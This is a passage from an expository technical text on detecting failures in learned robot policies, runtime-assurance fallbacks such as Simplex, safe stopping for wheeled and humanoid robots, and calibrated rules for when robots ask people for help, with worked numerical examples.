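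Sentinel detected more than 97% of the failures on simulated and real mobile robots. Its two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either did alone, according to Agia and colleagues. The conformal bound on false alarms applies only to the detector for erratic behaviour, so the vision-language model can raise the overall false-alarm rate above that bound.

FIPER instead raises an alarm only when the input has been unfamiliar and the policy's actions have been uncertain over a short period. Requiring both should prevent alarms about an unfamiliar tablecloth that the policy can handle. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks and calculates how widely they scatter over different possible movements. Römer and colleagues report that it detected failures more accurately and earlier than the methods they compared it with in five simulated and real environments.

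Suppose two independent detectors each catch 80% of failures and raise false alarms on 5% of successful tasks. If an alarm from either detector is enough, the pair catches 96% of failures, with false alarms on nearly 10% of successful tasks. If both must agree, it catches 64% of failures, with false alarms on 0.25% of successful tasks. Which rule is better depends on how serious a missed failure is, such as whether it leaves a plate in the wrong place or broken glass on the floor.

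*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which also learns only from successful runs. It condenses the policy's inputs and outputs into a single number and uses conformal calibration to set the threshold for flagging a failure. Xu and colleagues compared several such numbers and got the best results from an estimate of how probable the current observation would be in a successful run.

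SAFE uses failed runs too, which helps most on tasks that resemble its training data. Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt it and measured the share of failures it detected by the time they began, averaged over all thresholds with false alarm rates of up to 40%. A version of SAFE with a memory of earlier moments detected 65% on familiar simulated tasks but only 30% on tasks that required a new skill. On a real arm, it detected 45% on familiar tasks and 25% on new ones. Alarms raised at random at the start of runs would average 20%, so on the real arm, little of SAFE's ability carried over to new tasks.

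Part of the problem is that SAFE learns from failed runs by labelling every moment as failing, including the seconds when the robot was still doing well. Ma and colleagues argue that this blurs the difference between normal and failing behaviour and makes alarms come too early or too late. FailureSpot therefore uses people's labels for individual moments, but only in the runs its detector is least certain about. Podolinsky and colleagues instead train their monitor only on the part of a failed run before the mistake becomes obvious. Other ways of labelling reduced timely detection by 24% to 50% on their largest set of simulated tasks.

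### VLA-FAIL: two inexpensive signals on six real tasks

In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) wanted a monitor that needs no data from failed runs and is fast enough to work alongside a large policy. They combined a signal from internal activations with a comparison of successive action chunks.

For the first signal, they pass all the training data through the finished policy once and record the activations f before the last layer. These give an average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations normally vary together. During a run, the monitor computes

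d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

known as the squared Mahalanobis distance. It is large when the activations lie far from their average relative to their usual variation. The monitor computes it separately for each future action in the chunk and uses the largest value. Many VLAs generate actions by gradually transforming random noise, which would make the activations vary even if the scene stayed the same, so the monitor always uses the same noise sample for this measurement.

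The second signal is the difference between the overlapping parts of two chunks, divided by the robot's speed because a one-centimetre deviation matters more when the robot inserts a block than when it crosses the table. A running average smooths the result, because a robot may change its plan once without failing. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal exceeds its own conformal threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues tested it with the VLAs π0.5 and X-VLA on six real tasks, with about 80 runs each. The table shows the results for π0.5 as the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of failures detected. An area of 1 means that some threshold catches every failure without a false alarm.

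| Task | Chunk comparison alone | Activation distance alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cups | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stacking a T-shape | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Mixer | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination is reliable across tasks, but the table does not clearly support this. Averaged over the six tasks, the chunk comparison alone reaches 0.83 and the combination 0.77. With X-VLA, both reach 0.94. The test merged the two scores with a simple rule that the developers say is not optimal, so a better rule might change the result. The areas also cannot be compared between tasks, because a random score achieves an area equal to each task's share of failed runs.

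VLA-FAIL added 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes to make a prediction, and 3 milliseconds to the 136 X-VLA takes. The competing methods sampled 32 predictions at every step and were too slow to run live, so VLA-FAIL's developers had to test them on recordings.

VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which activations and actions both stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores part of the instruction. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding a vision-language model to catch these failures, which would make the design similar to Sentinel's.

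### SAFECAST: preparing the threshold for a changed scene

SAFECAST addresses the problem of working in a new home by making the calibration data more varied. Rajaprakash and colleagues rerun the policy on the same task with small changes, such as extra objects, a cluttered background or a reworded instruction. They use these runs to train SAFE's small network and set its threshold. They tested the method on a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, different lighting and other starting positions.

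The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, averaged over nine error levels.

| Detector | Real arm, π0 | Real arm, π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Varied runs for training only | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Varied runs for the threshold only | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Predicting failure every time | 0.73 | 0.77 |

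SAFECAST improves on SAFE with both policies. With π0, however, a detector that always predicts failure scores better than all the others because so many runs fail. Its recall is 1 and its precision equals the share p of failed runs, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). Its score of 0.73 means that about 58% of the runs failed. In the hypothetical fleet, where 10% of tasks fail, it would score only 0.18. The experiment shows that varied data help, but gives little idea of how useful the alarms would be on a robot that usually succeeds.

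Training the detector in simulation and calibrating it on physical runs can also save effort, and Rajaprakash and colleagues found that this worked better than using physical runs for both. Calibrating with varied runs makes it more plausible that a new home resembles the data, but does not guarantee it. For example, runs with extra mugs and reworded instructions do not represent a home where a dog pulls at the tablecloth.

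### Foresight: monitoring tasks that take thousands of steps

In a long task, whether an image shows a failure can depend on when it was taken. A plate on the table is normal before the robot grasps it, a sign of failure after the robot has tried to lift it, and correct after the robot has set the table. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a monitor that takes the whole course of the task into account.

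Foresight passes the current images and the policy's next action chunk to a world model, which predicts a compact description of the scene after those actions. A second network computes the failure score from all the predictions made so far. Developers only need to label each training run as a success or failure. The monitor does not use the policy's activations, so it can work with a closed policy as long as the planned actions are available. The world model's predictor and the scoring network still need training on runs from each new setting.

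The hardest test used simulated household tasks that combined driving and handling objects and lasted 8,557 steps on average. Foresight reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm. On real robots, Zhang and colleagues compared detectors by the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Foresight had the best results in three of four combinations of arm and policy, at 0.87 to 0.93. A version that judged each moment without the earlier ones reached only 0.50 to 0.59, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, which supports the idea that history matters.

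The accuracy figures are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues report the error level that gave the best result in the test. They are also far too low for household use. If a balanced accuracy of 0.78 came from detecting 78% of failures with a 22% false-alarm rate, the hypothetical fleet would have about 156 true alarms and 396 false ones a day.

### A monitor for a sorting line

In a factory, the correct arrangement of objects is often known in advance, and a monitor can check it directly. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) tested this in *Robot-WATCHDOG* on waste sorting at a moving conveyor belt and on table setting. Their software finds the relevant objects and the gripper in the camera image and tracks them as labelled points, along with the distance and direction between each pair. An arm that drops a bottle in the bin for cans may move normally, but the bottle's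 path differs from those in the demonstrations.

Rolland and colleagues compared two scores. The first measures how far each object strays from the demonstrated paths and whether objects move together in the usual way. The second measures the error of a neural network that predicts where the objects will go next. The first, simpler score did better overall, but the second did better on the conveyor, where objects arrive at varying times and keep moving.

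After calibration on the two tasks, the simpler score reached a Matthews correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.33 for the best competing method (1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These results come from a research dataset, not a working plant. The method requires rigid objects that the camera can tell apart, which excludes cloths and liquids. It suits a sorting line better than a living room, where the right place for a mug differs between families and may change from week to week.

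### Reading detection rate, false alarms and warning time together

A monitor can do well on two of the three measures (failures detected, false alarms and detection time) and badly on the third. A monitor that raises an alarm at the start of every task detects all failures as early as possible, but it also interrupts every task that would have succeeded. If it instead waits until the time limit and reports every unfinished task, it detects all those failures with no false alarms, but too late to prevent them.

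The usual definition of detection counts an alarm at any time during a failed run, so it does not penalize late alarms. In a simulated benchmark with X-VLA, Sentinel's detector for erratic behaviour had an almost perfect area under the precision-recall curve (1.00 to two decimal places), while VLA-FAIL had 0.94. Seligmann and colleagues also computed a measure of delay that takes precision into account and counts a missed failure as a delay of the whole run. On this measure, where lower is better, VLA-FAIL scored 0.18 and Sentinel's detector scored 0.31.

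Huang and colleagues report all three quantities for FoMo-FD. With the camera on the robot's wrist, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successful runs. For the failures it detected, the alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after onset. Most of the failures were artificial, such as an overridden gripper or simulated blood on the camera. Trained four times with different random starting values, the monitor detected an average of 93.4% of failures and raised false alarms on an average of 4.7% of successful runs. In the hypothetical fleet, the higher false-alarm rate would raise the number of false alarms from 45 to 85 a day.

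Even a good monitor produces many false alarms because successful tasks are much more common than failures. The fleet performs 2,000 tasks a day, of which about 200 fail. A monitor that catches 90% of failures and has a false alarm rate of 5% would raise about 180 correct alarms and 90 false ones a day.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks that would fail | 180 | 20 |
| 1,800 tasks that would succeed | 90 | 1,710 |

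Of the 270 alarms, two thirds are true. Each robot raises nearly three alarms a day, and one household in five has an undetected failure, if the failures are evenly spread. In general, if p is the share of tasks that fail, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of true alarms is

p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f).

Better policies make this share smaller. If the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, only about 20 tasks a day fail. The same monitor then gives 18 true alarms and 99 false ones, so about 15% of the alarms are true. People who receive the alarms may start to ignore them as the robot becomes more reliable. To keep two thirds of the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.5%. The conformal formula then requires at least 199 successful calibration runs instead of 19.

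Moving to unfamiliar surroundings has a similar effect. On new simulated tasks, the monitor that Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated for a 20% false alarm rate detected 62% of failures in time, with a false alarm rate of 37%. At these rates, the fleet would have about 124 timely alarms and 670 false ones a day. How disruptive a false alarm is depends on what the robot does next. A two-second pause is a minor nuisance, but a call to a person takes up working time.

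### Naming the kind of failure

An alarm would be more useful if it identified the type of failure, because the robot can retry after a missed grasp but needs a new plan after choosing the wrong object. Podolinsky and colleagues trained their monitor, a small network that reads a VLA's activations, to distinguish ten kinds of failure, such as a failed grasp, a wrong target or no progress.

The monitor was tested on a real robot arm with eight tabletop tasks, one of which was left out of training each time. Merging the rare kinds of failure left five classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The monitor named the right class in 54% of failures on tasks from the training data, but in only 21.7% on new tasks, which is practically chance. With three guesses it was right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for three random guesses. Results in simulation were somewhat better, at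 20% to 26% on new tasks compared with 14% for guessing.

The timing of the alarm does not explain the poor result, because the monitor's accuracy fell to 12% when the developers gave it the true moment of failure on the new real-robot tasks. The sample is small, with 254 failures in total, and more than half were failed grasps. Averaging by held-out task instead gives 61.5%, but the standard deviation is 44 percentage points, too large for a firm conclusion either way.

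Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that a robot could prepare for the most dangerous of the three most likely kinds of failure. This may be sensible on a familiar task, but on a new one the failure labels carry so little information that the robot's response should be safe whatever the cause, and a remote operator's screen should not present "failed grasp" as fact.

### Predicting failure and predicting harm

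All these monitors learn from or calibrate on whether the task succeeded, so a run in which the robot clears the table but knocks over a toddler counts as a success. If the developer includes this run among the 19 used for calibration, its high score can raise the threshold and make the monitor less sensitive to similar events. The developer therefore has to check successful runs for collisions and near misses before using them.

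Another limitation of the conformal guarantee is that it bounds false alarms, not missed events. A developer may care most about false alarms when the failure is a misplaced plate, but missed events matter more when it is an injury. Reversing the derivation bounds missed events instead. The developer would take the highest score from each of 19 recorded harmful events and set the threshold at the lowest of these. A new event of the same kind would then stay below the threshold at most 5% of the time. Developers can't collect 19 injuries for this purpose. They can use tests with dummies instead, but the bound then applies only to events that resemble those tests.

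Harm also often has to be detected sooner than task failure. A delay of one second is often acceptable when a robot is about to put a cup in the wrong place. But in one second an arm moving at half a metre per second travels half a metre, and a glass that slips from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in 0.4 seconds. A monitor for harm therefore needs signals with a direct physical meaning, such as the distance to a person, the speed of the arm and the force of a contact. These signals do not depend on whether the task is going well. A robot can be too close to a child while executing its task perfectly, and a task-failure score would not be expected to rise in that case. Seligmann and colleagues state that robots near people cannot rely on VLA-FAIL's predictions alone for safety, and that neither their monitor nor those they compared it with provides a formal safety guarantee.

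## Automatic fallback: reaching a safe state without a person

An alarm about a child in the robot's path prevents an injury only if the robot stops before it reaches the child. The distance it needs is

d = v·t + v²/(2b),

where v is its speed, t the time from the appearance of the hazard until the brakes take hold, and b the deceleration. A home robot that drives at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 m/s² covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.125 metres while braking, about 0.23 metres in all. If it waits three seconds for a remote operator to press a stop button, it has already driven 1.5 metres, and stronger brakes would not shorten that part. Speed matters too: at 1 m/s, even the automatic stop takes 0.7 metres.

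An attentive expert can also be unable to intervene. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn. His F-16 lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, noticed at once but could only call him on the radio. During the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

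### A simple controller behind a capable one

Engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. Like the assured autonomy introduced earlier, it pairs a capable but unproven primary controller with a monitor and a backup. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the protection does not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers can install a new learned policy without repeating the safety proof. They add that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

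The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade factory software without stopping the factory. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) starts from a weakness of the usual safeguard, in which several computers vote on each output. An upgrade has no effect if engineers install it on only a minority of the computers, because the others outvote them. If they upgrade the majority, faulty outputs from the new software can win the vote. Simplex instead keeps a trusted controller ready and checks new software by its effect on the physical system. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod standing on end, while audience members inserted bugs of their choice into the control program. By the developers' account, these changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse.

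Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses a sorting program to show how simple software can protect against failures in complex software. A fast, unverified program sorts a list. A small, verified program prevents it from adding or deleting items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

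No such quick test exists for most robot movements, because software often cannot determine whether a command is correct. Sha proposes allowing the command anyway if the physical system would still be recoverable afterwards. On the Boeing 777, for example, the sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a simpler one, which uses control laws from the older 747.

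### The rule for switching

In a home robot, the advanced controller is the learned policy, and the simple one might only be able to brake. The 2020 paper *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* defines a state as admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A robot ten centimetres from a wall and driving towards it at 0.5 m/s is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but it can no longer stop in time, so the state is not recoverable.

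Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the current state, and Reach(x, Δ) the set of all states that the advanced controller could bring about before the next check, Δ seconds later. The advanced controller keeps control only if

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Hobbs and colleagues' example of a car approaching a wall shows how to calculate R for a robot that brakes at 1 m/s². If the robot is moving at speed v, its state is recoverable when the distance to the wall is at least v²/2. At 0.5 m/s, the robot needs at least 0.125 metres.

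Suppose the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the brakes respond immediately, and the policy could accelerate at up to 1 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the robot may have moved 0.12 metres and reached 0.7 m/s, and it would need another 0.245 metres to stop. The policy may keep control only while the wall is at least 0.365 metres away. This is more than the 0.23 metres calculated for steady driving because the rule has to cover the worst command the policy could give. With a check every 0.05 seconds, 0.18 metres would be enough, so more frequent checks let a robot work closer to furniture.

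A monitor that reads the actual command can be less conservative. The monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses that command to predict the state one step ahead and switches if the prediction lies outside the safe region. When other vehicles are moving, the monitor also has to predict where they could go. The one in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) computes the vehicle's reachable states as it drives and switches if they overlap with an obstacle or with the states another vehicle could reach.

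For an arm carrying a plate between people, R has no such simple formula. Hobbs and colleagues explain that engineers can seldom compute R in advance for complex systems, and that the regions they do find are often much too small. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the robot stays safe and ends in a known safe condition, such as rest. Longer simulations have larger errors, so fallbacks that finish quickly are preferable. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the description of the recoverable region limits how good a switching rule can be.

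The design also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy takes over again as soon as the state is safe, it may drive straight back to the boundary, making the robot jerk back and forth. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* keeps the simple controller active for a minimum time so the motion can settle. Other designs wait until the robot reaches a particular position or a person approves the switch.

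Some systems avoid the abrupt switch by using a filter that changes the command only as much as safety requires, for example from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues say such filters remove the rapid switching known as chatter, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* lists chatter among their drawbacks and prefers Simplex for robots with little computing power.

### What the guarantee assumes

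If the robot starts in a recoverable state and the rule holds at every check, every later state is recoverable. This argument depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail in an ordinary home.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The robot starts in a recoverable state | Someone switches it on with one wheel over the edge of a staircase |
| The measured state is correct | The depth camera does not detect a glass door |
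| The robot moves as its model predicts | A wet floor halves the deceleration, so braking from 0.5 m/s takes 0.25 metres instead of 0.125 |
| People move no faster than the model allows | A child runs towards the robot |
| The monitor and simple controller run at every check | The operating system crashes |
| The safety constraints cover the harm | A hard stop avoids a collision but spills hot soup on someone |

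An assumption can change the result considerably, as the example of a running child shows. A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes for 0.5 seconds takes 0.7 seconds to stop. A child running at 2 m/s covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the robot has to react when the child is about 1.6 metres away. The child may still run into the robot after it has stopped.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. If an operating-system fault stops the simple controller or the monitor, safety is no longer guaranteed. Sha wants developers to verify that the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite the expected faults. One of his projects builds the simple controller into the circuits of a programmable chip, where operating-system faults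 cannot affect it.

The fallback can also cause harm. The developers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not start its manoeuvre during aerial refuelling or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. With false navigation data, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Similarly, a home robot that relies on a faulty rear sensor when retreating from one person could back into another.

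### Choosing between slowing down, stopping and cutting power

Braking is only one of the possible responses. The ladder below runs from mild to drastic.

| Response | Where it helps | Where it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A person enters the room | The person is already too close |
| Look again | The image is blurred or blocked | The arm keeps moving in the meantime |
| Retreat | The gripper touches something unexpected | Someone is standing behind the robot |
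| Put the load down | The robot holds a hot pan next to a clear counter | A child can reach the counter |
| Hold the position | The robot carries a full glass and nobody is near | The arm is pressing someone's hand against the table |
| Stop as fast as possible | Someone steps into the robot's path | The robot is carrying hot liquid or needs to move to keep its balance |
| Cut power to the motors | A wheeled robot stands on a level floor | The robot is standing on two legs, or a raised arm has no brakes |

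The robot should choose a response that fits the situation rather than always working through the list in order. If a child grabs the arm, the robot should stop immediately, but if a camera is blocked while the robot is stationary, it only needs to look again. The choice therefore needs to account for the robot's speed, load, posture and contacts, and for which sensors still work. Each response should also leave another safe response available, a property that Hobbs and colleagues call viability. For example, a retreat into a narrow corner is not viable if the robot can't move out of a person's way afterwards.

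Mild responses reduce the time lost to false alarms. In the earlier example, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate gave the hypothetical fleet 90 false alarms a day. If each one causes a two-second pause, the fleet loses three minutes a day. If each one makes a robot put down its load, crouch and restart, which might take a minute, the fleet loses an hour and a half. The greater danger is that people turn the protection off. One pilot in a study of the F-16 system thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Developers can therefore let a robot slow down on weak evidence, but should reserve disruptive responses for strong evidence or for hazards where a late response could injure someone.

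### Why a standing robot needs power to stay safe

In 1995, Sha and colleagues made the safety controller optional, for use where the physical system is not fail-safe, meaning it can cause damage when something breaks. A wheeled base on a level floor is nearly fail-safe. If its brakes engage when the power goes off, it stops and stays upright without any software.

A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting power to its legs while it is standing takes away whatever balance control it has. Its balance can fail even with the power on. Ngo (2026) reports in *China's Xpeng humanoid robot faceplants during public debut* that Iron, a humanoid made by the carmaker Xpeng, walked onto a stage in a Shenzhen shopping mall, turned to the crowd, lifted an arm and fell on its face before staff could catch it.

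Cutting a humanoid robot's power to prevent a slow bump could make it fall, causing an impact with more than fifty times the energy. A 70-kilogram robot walking at 0.5 m/s has a kinetic energy (½·m·v²) of about 9 joules, while a fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.7 metres releases about 480 joules (m·g·h). If the robot crouches first, so that the remaining drop is 0.3 metres, the fall releases about 200 joules. The best safe state is one from which the robot cannot fall any further, such as lying on the floor or sitting in a stable crouch, unloaded and still.

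An incident at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing shows the opposite problem, a robot that people struggled to shut down. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), a humanoid's remote connection reportedly failed during a demonstration. The robot toppled onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers tried to restrain it and switch it off. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026), based on a video report by the portal Cnwest, also describes a humanoid rolling on the floor at the conference. Neither report establishes the technical cause, and nothing suggests that a power cut caused the fall. If the connection did fail first, the robot had no working response to losing it.

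In Mint, the columnist Mala Bhargava writes that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off, and she calls for a hardware emergency stop that cuts power to movement. Such a stop would have suited the robot in Beijing once it was on its back. But cutting power to a humanoid standing next to a toddler could make it fall on the child. One solution is a button that starts a controlled crouch and cuts the power once the robot is down. The crouch must not depend on the software that may have failed, so it needs its own controller and sensors. It also needs a time limit after which the power goes off whether or not the robot is down, because a robot that thrashes instead of crouching may be more dangerous than one that falls.

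### Heartbeats and expiring commands

A crashed program cannot report that it has crashed, so the robot has to treat a lack of messages as a warning. A heartbeat is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals. If too many are missing, the receiver starts a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues write that a runtime assurance system can check for missing heartbeats and check whether incoming data fall within a reasonable range.

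A shorter time limit stops the robot sooner after a lost connection but causes more needless stops. Suppose a remote operator's computer sends a heartbeat every 0.05 seconds, and the robot stops after three missing messages in a row. If the network loses 1% of messages at random, the chance of losing three in a row is one in a million. But a robot receives 720,000 heartbeats in a ten-hour day, so the hypothetical fleet of 100 would make about 70 needless stops a day. Waiting for a fourth missing message cuts this to less than one a day, and at 0.5 m/s the robot travels only 2.5 centimetres further. Real losses tend to cluster, such as when a robot drives behind a thick wall, so developers have to measure the gaps in actual homes.

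A heartbeat shows only that some part of the sender is still running, and a program may keep sending heartbeats after the part that computes movements has frozen. Giving each command a short expiry time covers this case. If the command "drive forward at 0.5 m/s" expires after 0.2 seconds and no new one arrives, the robot brakes and stops within the 0.23 metres calculated earlier instead of continuing to drive.

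The robot should measure a command's age from when the sender issued it. If it measures from arrival, a command delayed two seconds in the network looks new. Measuring from the time of sending requires the sender's and robot's clocks to agree, so the robot also has to detect when they drift apart.

Actions from a learned policy need expiry times even when they aren't sent over a network, because the policy predicts them in chunks. At the slower rate given earlier for π0, a chunk of 50 actions lasts 2.5 seconds. If the policy freezes just after sending a chunk, a motor controller that executes all of it will keep moving the robot for 2.5 seconds based on an increasingly outdated image. The controller should discard the remaining actions and start the fallback when the next prediction is overdue.

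The safety check can also take too long. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction* describes designs that verify each proposed sequence of commands while the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if verification does not finish in time. The stored sequence might be to brake for a wheeled robot, but for a humanoid in mid-step it has to include finishing the step. The timer that triggers the stored sequence should run on separate hardware, so that the crash it is meant to detect does not stop the timer too.

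### Recovering and continuing the task

Once the robot is safe, it can often resume the task without help. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a system that tries three increasingly disruptive remedies. It first pauses for four to five seconds, in case the problem goes away. It then moves the arm about two centimetres, which changes the camera's view and may clear a false alarm. If the anomaly persists, the arm returns to a starting position similar to those of earlier successful runs and begins again.

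In one task, an arm had to reach a door handle. The researchers blocked its view with a hand or an object, or started it where the camera could not see the handle. In the other, an arm running the general-purpose policy Octo had to put an apple-like object into a bowl while the researchers covered, shook or removed the bowl.

| Task | No anomalies | Anomalies, no recovery | Anomalies, with recovery |
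|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the handle | 64% of 25 trials | 0% of 20 trials | 75% of 20 trials |
| Filling the bowl | 56% of 25 trials | 48% of 25 trials | 60% of 25 trials |

The improvement on the door handle task is too large to be due to chance. The bowl task improved by three successes in 25 trials, which could easily be due to chance. Octo already handled many of the disturbances, and recovery cannot correct a policy that drops the object too early.

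Starting again worked best. On the door-handle task, it resolved nine of 42 attempts, compared with three of 48 for pausing and three of 45 for the small movement. The order of the remedies may exaggerate the difference, at least on the bowl task. There, the researchers removed each disturbance after five to eight seconds, so the problem often had time to disappear before the arm started again. Santhanam and colleagues suggest testing each remedy separately.

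The system sometimes began a recovery when the robot could have continued. Many of these false alarms came from images blurred by the arm's movement. On a test set for the door-handle task, the detector found 82% of the anomalous images, and 74% of its alarms were correct. By these figures, it flagged about 28 of the 371 normal images, or 7.5%. At 15 images a second, even a normal run would soon trigger an alarm. Missed anomalies had worse consequences. In most of the remaining failures on this task, the detector missed a problem and the arm hit the handle. The detector used only camera images, and Santhanam and colleagues propose adding force or sound data to detect such collisions.

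Recovery needs stricter conditions in a home than in this experiment. A two-centimetre movement is harmless in front of a door handle but not when a child's fingers are between the gripper and the table, so the robot has to confirm that it is in a safe state before each attempt. The method also assumes that the task is still possible, but Gao and colleagues note that a failure can make it impossible. If the robot breaks a glass, for example, it should stay in its safe state and call a person.

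## When a robot asks for help, and how many people must stand by

A robot in a safe state can wait for a person, but every call for help takes up somebody's time. A table-clearing robot should call often enough that people can save plates it would otherwise break, but not so often that clearing the table by hand would be less trouble. The right frequency depends on how bad a failure would be and how many people are free to answer.

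### Comparing the cost of a call with the loss it prevents

Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it carries on alone, h the chance that help prevents the failure, L the cost of the failure and c the cost of asking. Asking lowers the expected loss by p·h·L, so the robot should ask when

p·h·L > c, which is the same as p > c/(h·L).

Suppose a call costs 2 dollars of an operator's time, a failure costs 40 dollars, and help always works. The robot should then ask whenever the risk of failure is above 2/40, or 5%. If help works only half the time, the threshold rises to 10%. If the failure is a cup in the wrong cupboard, which costs the household perhaps 1 dollar in annoyance, a call is never worthwhile, even when the mistake is certain. If the failure is a burn from a hot pan that costs 100,000 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.002%. No existing monitor can estimate a risk that small,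 so the robot should either ask every time before handling a hot pan or not handle one at all.

The rule also shows when an alarm justifies a call. With the monitor that produced 270 alarms a day in the hypothetical fleet, the risk of failure is about 67% after an alarm and about 1% without one. The 5% threshold lies between these, so the robot should call after every alarm and otherwise carry on. When the policy improves to 99.9% per step, only 15% of alarms are true, but this is still above the threshold, so a call is worth its cost. With that improved policy, a call is no longer worth its cost if a failure costs only 10 dollars and help works half the time, because the threshold is then 40%.

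Developers tend to concentrate on p and neglect h. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), which is about software agents rather than robots, argues that whether a different action now would change the outcome matters more than the likelihood of failure. Once a glass has left the gripper, failure is almost certain, but no operator can prevent it. The best time to ask for help is therefore often before the risk peaks. A robot that may be unable to carry a full tray should ask while the tray is still on the table, when the risk is perhaps 20% and help almost always works.

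### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains

The rule needs an estimate of the risk, and a language model's confidence is a poor one because the model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues presented in *Robots That Ask for Help* (2023), corrects for this with conformal calibration. The planner treats each step as a multiple-choice question, and the language model gives every option a confidence between 0 and 1. The robot keeps every option that reaches a threshold, then carries out the option if only one remains or asks a person to choose if there are several.

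Suppose someone says "put the glass away", and the model gives 0.55 to the dishwasher, 0.35 to the cupboard and 0.04 to the recycling bin. With a threshold of 0.2, the dishwasher and the cupboard both remain as options, so the robot asks whether the glass is dirty. With a threshold of 0.4, it would put the glass in the dishwasher without asking.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes how developers set this threshold. They collect practice tasks with known correct plans and record, for each task, the lowest confidence the model gave a correct action at any step. With 19 practice tasks and a target of 95%, the threshold is the lowest recorded value. By the same ranking argument as for the monitor, the lowest confidence in a new task from the same source has at most a 1 in 20 chance of falling below the threshold. The correct action therefore stays at or above the threshold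 at every step in at least 95% of tasks, and if the person always chooses correctly, the whole plan is correct at least that often.

This calibration limits wrong plans but not the number of questions, so a robot with a worse model asks more of them. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated grid world, where a small language model, Gemma3-1B, chose among six actions such as "turn left" and "pick up". Before any extra training, the robot had to ask at every step to meet the 95% target.

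Ordinary training on correct plans made the robot ask considerably fewer questions. CoFineLLM reduces the number further by recalculating the threshold during training and penalising the model when a wrong action passes the threshold along with the correct one.

| Target for correct plans | Steps with a question, ordinary training | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without any question, CoFineLLM |
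|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 92% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 70% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 50% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38% |

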